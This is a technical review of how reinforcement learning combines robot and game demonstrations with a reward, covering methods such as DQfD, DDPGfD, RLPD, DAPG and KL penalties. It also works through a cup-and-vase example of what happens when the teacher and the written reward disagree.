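The simulated tasks were to insert a peg into a hole, a hard drive into a computer case, a flexible clip into its housing and a cable into a socket. The sparse reward was 10 when the plug came within a small distance of its goal, which ended the episode, and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward measured progress in two phases, first towards the opening of the socket and then down to the bottom, because a robot rewarded simply for being near the goal learned to press the plug against the outside of the socket. The researchers also had to balance the two phases and weight each dimension of the error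 carefully.

A person guided a real arm by hand while the simulated arm followed it, using the same kind of action as the learner. Collecting 100 demonstrations per task, each about five seconds long, took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. DDPGfD learned nearly as well with the sparse reward as with the shaped one, and it outperformed ordinary DDPG even when DDPG had the shaped reward. It usually completed a task in a quarter to half as many steps as the person. Supervised imitation performed poorly on every task.

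The learner could solve the clip task with one demonstration, even though only the demonstration's final transition had a nonzero reward. The ten-minute recording session could therefore replace much of the work of designing a shaped reward. On a physical robot, DDPGfD with the sparse reward again learned the clip task faster than DDPG with the shaped reward, though Vecerik and colleagues report only two runs. They varied the number of demonstrations but not their quality, although DDPGfD still beat DDPG on the hard drive task, where the demonstrations were relatively poor.

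### A smaller role for imitation

In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) used the same 42 Atari games, with 128 copies of the learner playing in parallel. They dropped pretraining and fixed demonstrations at 25% of each batch. They applied the margin loss only to the teacher's highest-scoring episode, while the Q-learning losses still used all the demonstrations.

They compressed the values instead of the rewards, using the function

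h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The program undoes the compression before adding the next reward and applies it again afterwards. Five rewards of 10 now have a compressed total of about 6.6, and one reward of 25,000 has a compressed value of about 407, so the larger total is still valued more highly. Pohlen and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the game is deterministic. They also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, so a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value instead of less than 1%. An additional loss kept the values stable at the higher discount factor.

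With a larger network, the program exceeded an average human player on 40 games and the teacher's best episode on 34. It scored about 27,900 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, six times DQfD's score. Removing the demonstrations severely reduced scores on such games, where rewards are sparse. On games that a learner can explore without help, such as *Seaquest*, the demonstrations gave no benefit or did harm. Removing only the margin loss made no significant difference, unlike in DQfD. Pohlen and colleagues think this is because they had applied the loss to just one episode per game. They tested individual components on only six games, so the results do not show that an imitation term is generally unnecessary.

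*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which uses neither pretraining nor an imitation term. RLPD draws half of each batch from old data and half from the learner's new experience. The old data can be a few good demonstrations or a large collection of mediocre attempts.

Equal sampling keeps both the demonstrations and the learner's own experience in use. If the buffer starts with 2,500 demonstrated transitions and the learner adds 97,500 of its own, random draws from the whole buffer would contain only 2.5% demonstrations. With a million old transitions and 10,000 new ones, the learner would hardly train on its own experience. In experiments, filling the buffer with large amounts of mediocre data gave the learner a good start but limited its later improvement, while equal sampling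 avoided this.

RLPD has no margin loss, so it needs another way to limit ungrounded values. The critic can overestimate an untried action, which the actor then chooses, and the next update uses the inflated value. Over repeated updates, values can grow without limit. RLPD uses layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network so that the last layer's weights bound every value. The critic can still rate an untried action highly, and the learner can try it to test the estimate. RLPD also trains ten critics together and makes many updates per step, which helps it learn quickly from limited data.

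Ball and colleagues tested this with a simulated hand that had to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball, using just 22 human demonstrations from an original 500 recordings. RLPD still did better than the previous best method, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. The exact share of samples taken from old data mattered less. A share of 25% was slightly better in the end on one walking task but worse on tasks with sparse rewards, and 50% was the best compromise overall.

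| Work | Imitation term | Demonstrations or old data in each batch | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hester and colleagues | Margin loss on all demonstrations | Varies with priorities | Logarithm of each game reward |
| Vecerik and colleagues | None | Varies with priorities | Sparse or shaped |
| Pohlen and colleagues | Margin loss on the best episode | 25% | Original game score |
| Ball and colleagues | None | 50% | Sparse or dense, depending on the task |

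### What researchers use now

RLPD has become a common choice for robots that learn by practice. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, adopted it because it learns efficiently, can easily use earlier data and is simple to debug. *USER* (2026), a system for real-world robot learning, includes RLPD with a 50% share of demonstrations. *PAKT* (2026) also samples equally from demonstrations and the robot's experience. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses the same split and adds recordings of people taking over to correct the robot.

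The equal split is a convention more than a rule. *PolicyIK* (2026), which trains robot arms to reach precise positions, takes 25% of each batch from demonstrations. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticizes random sampling for ignoring how useful each transition is to the current policy, and samples more selectively. But simple mixing is a strong method. It learned fastest of the individual strategies that Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov compared on simulated robot arms in *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026).

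Some algorithms, including the widely used PPO, cannot use a buffer in this way. PPO learns from actions that the current policy has just taken, so a teacher's old actions do not fit its updates. Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both RLPD and PPO on *DexArena*, a set of simulated tasks for robot hands. They gave PPO the demonstrations through behaviour cloning and restarts from recorded states.

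### Where the reward enters

Every demonstrated transition in the buffer needs a reward label, since the Q-learning target includes the reward. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018), the learner collects these labels during practice. It asks the teacher for an action only when it is unusually uncertain, then carries out the action itself, so the environment supplies the label immediately.

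For complete recordings of a robot task, someone has to compute the reward labels from the recorded states. Ping and colleagues store a sparse reward with every frame, based on conditions such as how far a part has gone into its socket. Most of these conditions must hold for 3 to 40 consecutive steps, so a brief lucky contact does not count as success.

Changing the reward function also requires changing the reward labels on the demonstrations. If an engineer adds a penalty for hitting the rack, old recordings of a noisy but successful placement still carry a reward of 1, while the learner gets less for the same movement. The critic would then learn from two different tasks. *PolicyIK* avoids this by recomputing the demonstrations' rewards with the reward function used in training. This is only possible if the recordings contain what the new reward function measures, and a recording of joint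 angles and the mug's position may not show how hard the mug hit the rack.

The SQIL method avoids manual labels by giving every demonstrated transition the same fixed reward, as *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) explains. This fixed reward shows only that a step came from the teacher, not how well the step did under a predefined reward.

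The margin loss formula contains action values and the teacher's choice but no reward label, so it favours the teacher's action even if the reward favours another. Suppose the values of 2.0 and 2.5 in the earlier example are accurate, and the second action is better because it racks the mug sooner. The loss is still 1.3, and training still pushes the value of the teacher's slower action above that of the faster one, which may prevent the learner from improving on the teacher. Pohlen and colleagues reduce this pressure by imitating only the episode with the highest score, so the reward determines which demonstration is copied. RLPD gives the teacher's action no such advantage. If the labels give a faster placement a higher return, the critic will learn to give it a higher value, however carefully the teacher set the mug down.

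## Demonstrations in the policy: pretraining, imitation losses and penalties

RLPD's demonstrations affect its policy only through the critic's action values. Engineers can also train the policy directly on the recordings. The simplest way is to clone the teacher and then improve the clone by reinforcement learning, so that the robot's first attempts with the mug already resemble the teacher's. A clone can lose its skill once reinforcement learning begins, so many methods keep pulling the policy towards the teacher's behaviour while it learns. That pull has to weaken eventually, or the robot will never learn to place the mug faster than the teacher does.

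### From cloned moves to self-play

AlphaGo's reinforcement learning started from the weights of a network trained to predict expert moves, as *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) describes. In self-play, the reward at the end of each game was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The program learned from these results by a policy gradient method. In its simplest form, this method makes every move in a won game slightly more likely and every move in a lost game slightly less likely. Many bad moves occur in won games, but good moves are more likely than bad ones to occur there, so the good moves gain probability over many games. The method needs no estimate of action values. AlphaGo's value network came later and learned to predict the winner of games that the improved policy played against itself.

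AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It started from random moves, learned only from self-play, and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It also used a different training algorithm, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the human data, but it shows that a Go program can become this strong without that data. In self-play, one side wins every game and the opponent is exactly as strong as the player, so even a random player receives informative rewards from the start. A robot that moves at random near a mug has no such opponent and almost always receives a reward of 0.

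### Why a good clone can get worse

Learning from final results alone takes many attempts, so robot learners often use an actor-critic algorithm instead. But an untrained critic can make a cloned policy worse. Suppose the policy correctly moves the gripper 1 centimetre left, but the critic happens to give its highest value to a move 3 centimetres right. The next updates shift the policy to the right. The critic will eventually learn from the robot's failures, but with a sparse reward these all earn 0, and by then the robot may no longer reach the rack.

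Uchendu and colleagues ran into this problem when they copied their guide policy into a learner. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem with a simulated arm that stacked blocks. The cloned policy stacked two blocks in 65% of attempts. Reinforcement learning with an untrained critic destroyed that policy within the first epoch, and the learner never did better than the clone. Training the critic on stored data beforehand did not help, because the critic had not yet been trained on the results of this particular policy's actions.

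Zhang and Ma (2018) approached the problem in *Pretraining Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithms With Expert Demonstrations* by using the recordings to correct the critic as well. Their method relies on the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the policy would do in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The expected discounted sum of the learner's advantages along the teacher's path equals the teacher's return minus the learner's return. The sum is therefore positive whenever the teacher does better than the learner. If the critic's estimates along the demonstrations add up to −0.2, for example, the critic is wrong, and training adjusts it.

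The correction does not require reward labels in the demonstrations. The teacher need not be optimal but must be better than the current learner, so Zhang and Ma apply the correction only for a limited time at the beginning. They report that the algorithms learn faster with this pretraining than without it. However, their teachers were programs trained with the same algorithms on the same reward, so the teachers' behavior was very unlikely to conflict with that reward.

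### An imitation term that fades

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used a policy gradient method, which they considered more stable than methods that learn from a replay buffer. Their algorithm, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), starts from a clone and keeps an imitation term during practice. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022), which uses the same algorithm, gives the direction of each update as

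g = Σ ∇log π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ ∇log π(a|s) · w(s, a)

The sum with A runs over the learner's own steps, and the sum with w runs over the demonstrations. The expression ∇log π(a|s) is the change to the network's weights that makes action a more likely in state s. During practice, the learner makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The sum over demonstrations makes every demonstrated action more likely, whether or not its advantage is positive, by an amount that depends on the weight w. With w fixed at 1 and no practice, the formula reduces to behaviour cloning.

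The weight decays exponentially towards zero. If it shrank by 5% at each iteration, less than 1% would remain after 100 iterations, and the reward would then determine almost the whole update.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested DAPG on a simulated hand with 24 joints, which had to move a ball to a target, turn a pen, open a latched door and hammer in a nail. They used 25 demonstrations per task. A person recorded most of them in virtual reality with a sensor glove, but turning a pen proved too hard without a sense of touch, so the demonstrations for that task came from a program trained on a carefully shaped reward.

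Reinforcement learning solved the tasks without demonstrations only after a lot of manual work on the reward, and the resulting movements were odd and easily disturbed. Rajeswaran and colleagues report that demonstrations reduced practice by a factor of up to 30, to the equivalent of a few hours on a robot. The movements also looked more human and were more robust to changes in the environment. DAPG did much better than DDPGfD, which uses demonstrations only in the replay buffer. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later applied DAPG to physical robot hands.

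In a pilot study for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a policy trained with the original recordings was less reliable outside the area used in training. It moved the ball successfully in over 95% of attempts within that 30-centimetre-wide area, but in only 69% across the full 50 centimetres.

### Copying only where the critic agrees

A fixed timetable takes no account of whether the teacher's action is still better than the learner's. Nair and colleagues let the critic decide this for each demonstrated state. Their imitation loss is the squared distance between the learner's action and the teacher's, summed over a batch of demonstrated steps:

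L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

The last factor, the filter, equals 1 when the critic gives the teacher's action a higher value than the learner's, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher moved the gripper 1 centimetre and the learner would move it 2. If the critic values these moves at 0.6 and 0.5, the loss pulls the learner towards the teacher's move. Once the critic values them at 0.6 and 0.7, the loss for that state is zero and the learner can keep its own action, whereas DQfD's margin loss would still apply.

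An untrained critic can make the filter reject good demonstrations or keep bad ones, so Nair and colleagues also put the demonstrations in the replay buffer to train the critic. They added hindsight experience replay, which stores every attempt a second time with the blocks' final positions as the goal, so that a failed attempt also provides an example of success.

They collected 100 demonstrations of stacking six blocks and used parts of them for shorter towers. The sparse reward required every block to be in place, while the step reward counted the blocks in place. The table shows each method's best success rate, taking the median over runs. A dash means they did not report a result.

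| Blocks and reward | Filtered imitation | Filtered imitation with restarts | Behaviour cloning | No demonstrations | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

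The three-block results come from five runs per method, the four- and five-block results from two, and the six-block results from one. The large differences on short towers are therefore convincing, but the comparison at six blocks is weak evidence.

When Nair and colleagues removed the imitation loss, the learner took about twice as long to stack three blocks and never managed four, even though it still had the demonstrations in its buffer. It placed one more block and then stopped, because another attempt might knock over the tower and lose the reward it already had. With the imitation loss, it kept stacking. The filter sped up learning on three blocks but had mixed effects on taller towers, perhaps because the step reward gave the learner enough information to overcome the teacher's mistakes without the filter.

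### Matching the teacher's states as well as its actions

Both of these losses compare actions in states that the teacher visited, but they do not directly measure whether the learner reaches those states. *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations* (Kang, Jie and Feng, 2018) addresses this by comparing occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is how often it visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. A robot that never picks up the mug has an occupancy of 0 for every state with the mug in its gripper, so its occupancy measure differs from the teacher's even if it would act well in those states.

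The learner cannot calculate this difference directly, because it has only a few recordings of the teacher. Kang and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, a network that receives a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the learner. With enough data, the best possible discriminator gives

D(s, a) = ρ_learner(s, a) / [ρ_learner(s, a) + ρ_teacher(s, a)]

If the learner produces a pair nine times as often as the teacher, D is 0.9. If the teacher produces it nine times as often, D is 0.1. The learner's reward becomes

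r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · log D(s, a)

With λ = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.01 for the pair typical of the learner and 0.23 for the pair typical of the teacher. The algorithm alternates between training the discriminator on fresh behaviour and training the policy on the updated reward. As the learner becomes more like the teacher, D approaches 0.5 everywhere and the bonus no longer favours any action.

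Because the imitation term is now part of the reward, the learner plans for it. It may take a step unlike the teacher's, such as standing a fallen mug upright, to get back to familiar states. The bonus can also change which policy is best, since it is not a difference in potentials and does not cancel over an episode. It is always positive, so the learner can gain by taking longer unless λ is small enough for the task reward to outweigh the extra bonus.

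Kang and colleagues assume that the teacher's actions have a clear advantage over the learner's early in training, but not that the teacher is better than every policy. In simulated walking and running tasks with sparse rewards, they report that their method outperformed five others, even with few and imperfect demonstrations, and scored about as well as learners given a dense reward.

### Penalising departures from a clone

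Another approach turns the demonstrations into a reference policy π₀, usually a clone, and charges the learner for departing from it. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

The KL divergence between the learner and the clone is 0 when the two policies agree, and it grows as the learner favours actions that are unlikely under the clone. At every step, the learner's reward r becomes r − β · KL, where β sets the size of the penalty.

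This objective has an exact solution. In a given state with fixed action values, the learner chooses probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a) − β · Σ π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. At the best choice, no such shift can improve the total. The derivative with respect to each probability must therefore be the same number c for every action:

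Q(s, a) − β · log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] − β = c

Solving for the logarithm and taking exponentials of both sides gives

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β) · exp(−1 − c/β)

The last factor is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Leaving it out,

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β)

The learner starts from the clone's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value, Q. When an episode has many steps, Q must also include future penalties and depends on how the policy will act later, so algorithms alternate between estimating Q and updating the policy.

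The parameter β is measured in the same units as the reward. If one action is worth β more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, compared with the clone. Doubling every reward without doubling β would weaken the pull of the teacher. Suppose the clone places the mug slowly 80% of the time and quickly 20% of the time, and the values of these actions are 0.5 and 0.7:

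| β | Slow placement | Fast placement |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.02 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

If the clone assigns an action a probability of exactly 0, that probability stays at 0 for every β, however valuable the action is. This is one reason to use a clone that assigns some probability to actions the teacher never took. The choice of β matters most when the reward and the teacher favour different actions.

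### When the clone is overconfident

For robot movements, the clone usually predicts a normal distribution, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ that expresses its uncertainty. If the learner's mean is μ, the penalty includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

A difference of 1 centimetre contributes 0.5 when σ₀ is 1 centimetre, but 5,000 when σ₀ is 0.01 centimetres. The larger value is reasonable if there is good evidence for the clone's small σ₀.

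In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed that a cloned policy often does not become more uncertain away from the demonstrations. They cloned demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door and measured the clone's uncertainty in different states. It should have grown away from the recordings, where the clone could only guess, but it fell almost to zero and kept falling during training. Cloning trains the network only to fit the recorded actions, so nothing makes it uncertain elsewhere.

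The penalty is then strongest in the situations that the recordings cover least. If the mug has fallen over and no recording shows this, the clone may still predict some movement with great confidence, and the learner receives a large penalty for trying to pick the mug up. Rudner and colleagues proved that the updates to the policy grow without limit as σ₀ approaches zero, and their experiments found slow, unstable learning and worse final policies.

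A lower limit on σ₀ keeps the numbers manageable, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards bad guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a model that bases its predictions on how similar the present state is to the recorded ones and becomes less certain as that similarity decreases. The penalty is then strong near the demonstrations and weakens with distance from them. This method clearly outperformed other leading methods on simulated walking and hand tasks.

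### Which choices mattered in later comparisons

Demonstrations can be used in so many ways that it is hard to tell which ones account for a good result. In Rainbow-DemoRL, Bhatt and colleagues tested methods separately and in combination, on simulated arms that picked up, pushed and stacked cubes. Of the single methods, simply mixing in demonstrations learned fastest. The best combination added only a cloned starting policy, with an untrained critic, to this mixing. Combinations that included both mixing and an imitation loss performed almost as well.

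More elaborate pretraining of the critic often slowed learning. The pretraining methods tested deliberately give low values to actions missing from the recordings. This protects against values the recordings don't support, but the learner must correct those low estimates when it starts to practise. On harder tasks, the imitation loss and some forms of critic pretraining became more useful, while mixing in demonstrations became relatively less useful.

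The success of a clone with an untrained critic seems to contradict Nair and colleagues. Demonstrations in the training batches probably explain at most part of the difference, because a cloned start also helped without them. The experiments also differed in their rewards and demonstrations. Bhatt and colleagues used dense rewards, which let a critic learn from failed attempts, and 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations per task from a program trained on the same reward. Nair and colleagues had a sparse reward and 100 human recordings. An engineer with a few recordings of mugs and a reward of 1 for success is closer to the situation of Nair and colleagues.

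Two papers from October 2026 look for better ways to reduce the teacher's influence. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), either the teacher or the learner controls each block of 100 steps. The probability that the teacher controls a block rises if its blocks earn more reward than the learner's and falls if they earn less. The learner also imitates the teacher during the teacher's blocks. A small penalty for using the teacher ensures that the learner takes over once the two are equally good. Without this penalty, the teacher kept some control on 13 of 25 movement tasks.

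The table compares how much practice the methods needed on those 25 tasks to reach 75% of the best final return that any method achieved.

| Method | Median practice steps |
|---|---|
| Learned handover | 4.8 million |
| Jump-start | 5.6 million |
| Cloning, then PPO | 6.1 million |
| PPO without a teacher | 10.1 million |

On nine maze tasks with sparse rewards, cloning followed by PPO was the fastest of these methods but collapsed on some of the largest mazes, while the learned handover did not. When Affinita and colleagues replaced the learned handover with a fixed schedule, no single schedule worked well on every task. An imitation term that was too strong held the learner back, but on some humanoid tasks the learner made no progress without any imitation term.

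In their most striking result, the teacher planned the shortest route across a slippery frozen lake without accounting for the slipping, and always fell into a hole. The learner kept the general route but moved away from the holes, and reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts. Jump-starting reached it in 28%, and cloning followed by PPO never did. The teacher was a program that the algorithm could call on to act at any time, so the result does not directly apply to a fixed set of recordings.

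*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Sanctuary AI, does start from recordings. Its method, TIGER, trains a clone to predict the next few actions and calculates where these would take the gripper. The learner receives a small reward for moving closer to that position and orientation, but can choose its own actions to get there. It also receives the position as part of its input.

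Asayesh and colleagues added this guidance to an existing method in which the critic chooses between the clone's action and the learner's. The guidance hardly changed final success on easy simulated tasks. On a task that required hanging up a tool, the clone succeeded in 50% of attempts, the existing method in none and the guided learner in 79%. They also trained a physical arm to insert an object into a rotating slot, using 50 demonstrations in which the slot never moved. After about three hours of practice, the guided learner succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 10% for the clone and 77.5% for the better of two runs without guidance. Each method had only two training runs on the physical robot, so the gap between the two learners is less certain than their lead over the clone.

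TIGER rewards changes in closeness to the target, much like potential-based shaping. But the target moves every few steps, so the rewards do not cancel over an episode. Asayesh and colleagues therefore limit the total guidance reward for a failed attempt to about two-thirds of the reward for success. With this limit, a robot that follows the clone's path but drops the mug should earn less than one that racks the mug by another route.

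## The assumption that the reward agrees with the teacher

When a trained robot takes a different route from its teacher, it may have found a better one, or it may have given up something the teacher cared about. Researchers who combine demonstrations with a reward usually assume the two agree at least roughly. Li, Kash and Hofmann (2018), in *Learning good policies from suboptimal demonstrations*, note that most results on imitation assume a good teacher, although such teachers are hard to find in practice. How much agreement a method needs depends on how it uses the demonstrations.

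### Three strengths of agreement

The agreement between reward and teacher can hold in three strengths. The predefined reward is the yardstick in each.

- The teacher has a head start if her expected return is higher than that of the learner's starting policy.
- Local agreement holds if the teacher's action is at least as good as the learner's in every demonstrated state s, so that Q(s, a_teacher) ≥ Q(s, a_learner). Q assumes that the learner acts from the next step on.
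- The teacher is optimal if no policy has a higher expected return than hers.

Almost any teacher who finishes a task starts out ahead of a robot that moves at random. Local agreement is more demanding because it requires the teacher's action to be at least as good as the learner's in every demonstrated state. The learner's advantages, summed along the teacher's path, equal the teacher's return minus the learner's, so local agreement implies that the teacher's return is at least as high. But local agreement compares the teacher with the current learner, so it ends as soon as the learner does better in a single demonstrated state.

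Local agreement can fail even when the teacher is optimal. For example, braking late may be the best action for a racing driver but a terrible one for a learner who cannot yet steer through the bend that follows.

Kang and colleagues assume that the teacher has an early advantage over the learner, which is a form of local agreement between the reward and the teacher, with a margin δ. Their guarantee of improvement includes the term δ/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a margin of 0.1 adds 10 to the bound. This contribution falls to zero as the learner catches up with the teacher.

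The table shows what each method needs if the demonstrations are to speed up learning without making the final policy worse under the reward.

| Method | Agreement needed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts from recorded states | Head start | Until the learner starts from the beginning |
| Recordings in the replay buffer, no imitation term | Head start | Early in training |
| Zhang and Ma's correction of the critic | Head start over the current learner | A limited period at the start |
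| Potential-based shaping | Head start for speed, none for the best policy | Early in training |
| Decaying imitation loss | Local agreement | Until the weight is near zero |
| Filtered imitation loss | Local agreement, which the critic checks in each state | Wherever the check succeeds |
| Permanent margin loss | Optimal teacher | Throughout |
| Fixed penalty for leaving a clone | Optimal teacher | Throughout |

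### A cup, a vase and two paths

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room. It earns 20 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step, with no discounting. The short path takes 6 steps, for a return of 14, and passes close to a vase. The long path takes 10 steps, for a return of 10. The teacher usually takes the long path, so she earns a higher return than a robot that wanders about, but she is not optimal under this reward. Local agreement holds at the fork only until the learner starts to prefer the short path.

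Treat the path as a single choice, and suppose that a clone of the teacher picks the short path 5% of the time. Under the penalised-policy formula, the learner multiplies the clone's probability for each path by exp(return/β). The odds of the short path are then

(0.05 / 0.95) · exp(4/β)

At β = 1 the odds are about 2.9 to 1, so the robot takes the short path 74% of the time. That share falls to 28% at β = 2 and 12.5% at β = 4.

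The clone's bias toward the long path acts as a penalty of about 2.9β points on the short path, since the two paths are equally likely when 4/β equals log 19, or about 2.9. The penalty is smaller than the 4 points the short path saves when β = 1, and larger when β = 2. An engineer who chooses β therefore sets the penalty for departing from the teacher, and this penalty is the same whether the teacher was protecting the vase or following a habit.

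A permanent margin loss acts on the values instead. With Hester and colleagues' margin of 0.8, accurate values of 14 and 10 give a loss of 14.8 − 10 = 4.8. The gradient of the margin loss is constant, while that of the squared Q-learning loss grows as a value moves away from its target. In a simplified case where both losses have a weight of 1 and the learner trains equally often on each path, the values settle at 13.5 and 10.5, so the robot still takes the short path.

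But a learner that begins by imitating the teacher rarely tries the short path. If it trains on the demonstrated choice r times as often as on its own trips past the vase, the value it learns for the short path falls to 14 − r/2. Once r exceeds 7, this value is below 10.5, so the robot stays on the long path. The margin loss would also keep it there with equal training if all rewards were a tenth as large, because the paths would then differ by only 0.4.

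If the imitation term decays, the reward eventually determines which path the learner chooses. Suppose β starts at 4 and falls by 5% at each iteration. If the learner has accurate values for both paths, it becomes more likely than not to choose the short one after 22 iterations, and chooses it with 99% probability after 40. The schedule is hard to choose. *SCAPE* (2021), which teaches robots how stiffly to move, points out that nobody knows in advance how quickly dependence on the demonstrations should fall, and that a reduced weight still makes the learner copy undesirable behaviour.

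At the fork, the short path is worth 14 and the demonstrated path 10, so Nair and colleagues' filter switches the imitation loss off once the learner prefers the short path. Before the robot has tried that path, however, the critic's estimate of its value is only a guess. An estimate of 8 would keep the imitation loss on, and an estimate of 30 for walking into a wall would switch it off. *SCAPE* uses the filter because its demonstrations are not near-optimal, but warns that the abrupt switching can make the updates oscillate and stop the policy from settling. In every comparison in *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse than gradually reducing the weight on the imitation loss. The paper suggests this was because the filter lacks a smooth transition and the critic makes mistakes early in training.

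Potential-based shaping does not change which path is best under the reward. If the potential is 3 at the start and 0 at the goal, both returns fall by 3, to 11 for the short path and 7 for the teacher's path, so the difference is still 4. Extra shaping rewards along the teacher's path may lead the robot that way at first, but with enough exploration it ends up on the short path.

The discriminator bonus of Kang and colleagues has no such guarantee. When the discriminator cannot tell learner from teacher, the bonus is 0.69λ at every step, so with λ above about 1.44 the robot gains reward by wandering around with the cup. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) warns that such a bonus can lead an agent to circle the goal without reaching it, and reports that training with it was very unstable and usually failed. To correct this, the paper subtracts 0.69, or the average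 bonus in each batch. This removes the reward for wandering when the discriminator cannot tell learner from teacher, but the bonus can still favour one path over the other.

None of these calculations includes the vase. A robot that stays on the long path does so because the pull of the recordings is worth more than 4 points, and it would take the same path if someone removed the vase.

### Why the teacher and the reward disagree

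The teacher may simply be weak. She may steer badly, or never have noticed that there is a shorter path.

The teacher may also have another objective, such as keeping the vase intact. People differ in these objectives even when doing the same task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) asked three people to play a racing game and expected conservative players to slow down before a U-turn and aggressive ones not to. One reward cannot match both styles equally well.

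Sometimes the teacher has information that the learner lacks. She may know that the vase wobbles when someone walks past, which the robot can't tell from its camera image. Hester and colleagues found that in most Atari games their imitator could not perfectly predict the player's actions, even on the recordings used for training. They suggested that people may use information missing from the learner's state. The state in those experiments was four small greyscale images, so a player who remembered an earlier screen knew more than the learner.

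Differences in body and time preference can have the same effect. A person demonstrating the route on foot may need more room beside the vase than a narrow robot does. The reward also subtracts 1 for each step. For a teacher in no hurry, the penalty might be only 0.1, and the two paths would then be worth 19.4 and 19. Even a slight worry about the vase would then be enough to make her take the long path.

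Finally, the reward may be wrong because the engineer left out a term. Suppose the robot has a one-in-ten chance of knocking over the vase on the short path, and the owner would count a broken vase as a loss of 50. With that loss included, the short path is worth 14 − 5 = 9 on average, less than the long path's 10, so the teacher was right to take the long path.

### Why the recordings do not show which is at fault

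Suppose the teacher took the long path in 95 of 100 recordings. The reward may be correct and she did not know about the short path until late in the session, or she may have been avoiding the vase and forgot it five times. Both explanations fit the recorded states and actions, and the written reward assigns the same returns under both. A hundred more recordings in the same room would probably look much the same.

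Occasional random slips cannot explain her 95 long trips. If she knew both paths and cared only about the written reward, she would still take the better path more often than the worse one despite such slips. The long trips therefore need a systematic cause, which could be either ignorance or concern for the vase.

New evidence can help distinguish between these explanations. An engineer can move the vase and record her again. If she now takes the short path, the vase was probably why she avoided it. The engineer can also show her the short path and ask why she avoids it. Both tests provide information that was in neither the original recordings nor the reward.

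Technical definitions often assume that the reward is the right standard for judging the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a perfect teacher as one whose policy maximises the expected return. A teacher is imperfect if any other policy, whether close to hers or quite different, would achieve a higher expected return. A careful teacher who protects the vase therefore counts as imperfect as long as the reward omits it.

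### Methods that treat the reward as correct

Gao and colleagues wanted a learner that could use bad demonstrations without imitating them. Their method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), has no imitation loss. It derives the policy from the action values:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α), where V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

The parameter α sets how much randomness remains. NAC's main update acts on the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) to keep down the values of untried actions, which the data doesn't support. The derivative of V with respect to each action's value is that action's probability, so if two actions are equally likely, an update of size 1 raises the recorded action's value by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5.

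If the recorded action turns out worse than the critic estimated, the signs reverse and that action becomes less likely. NAC can therefore learn from a demonstration what not to do, if the recordings include rewards. In theory the update also needs a correction for the difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's, but Gao and colleagues left it out because the method worked better without it.

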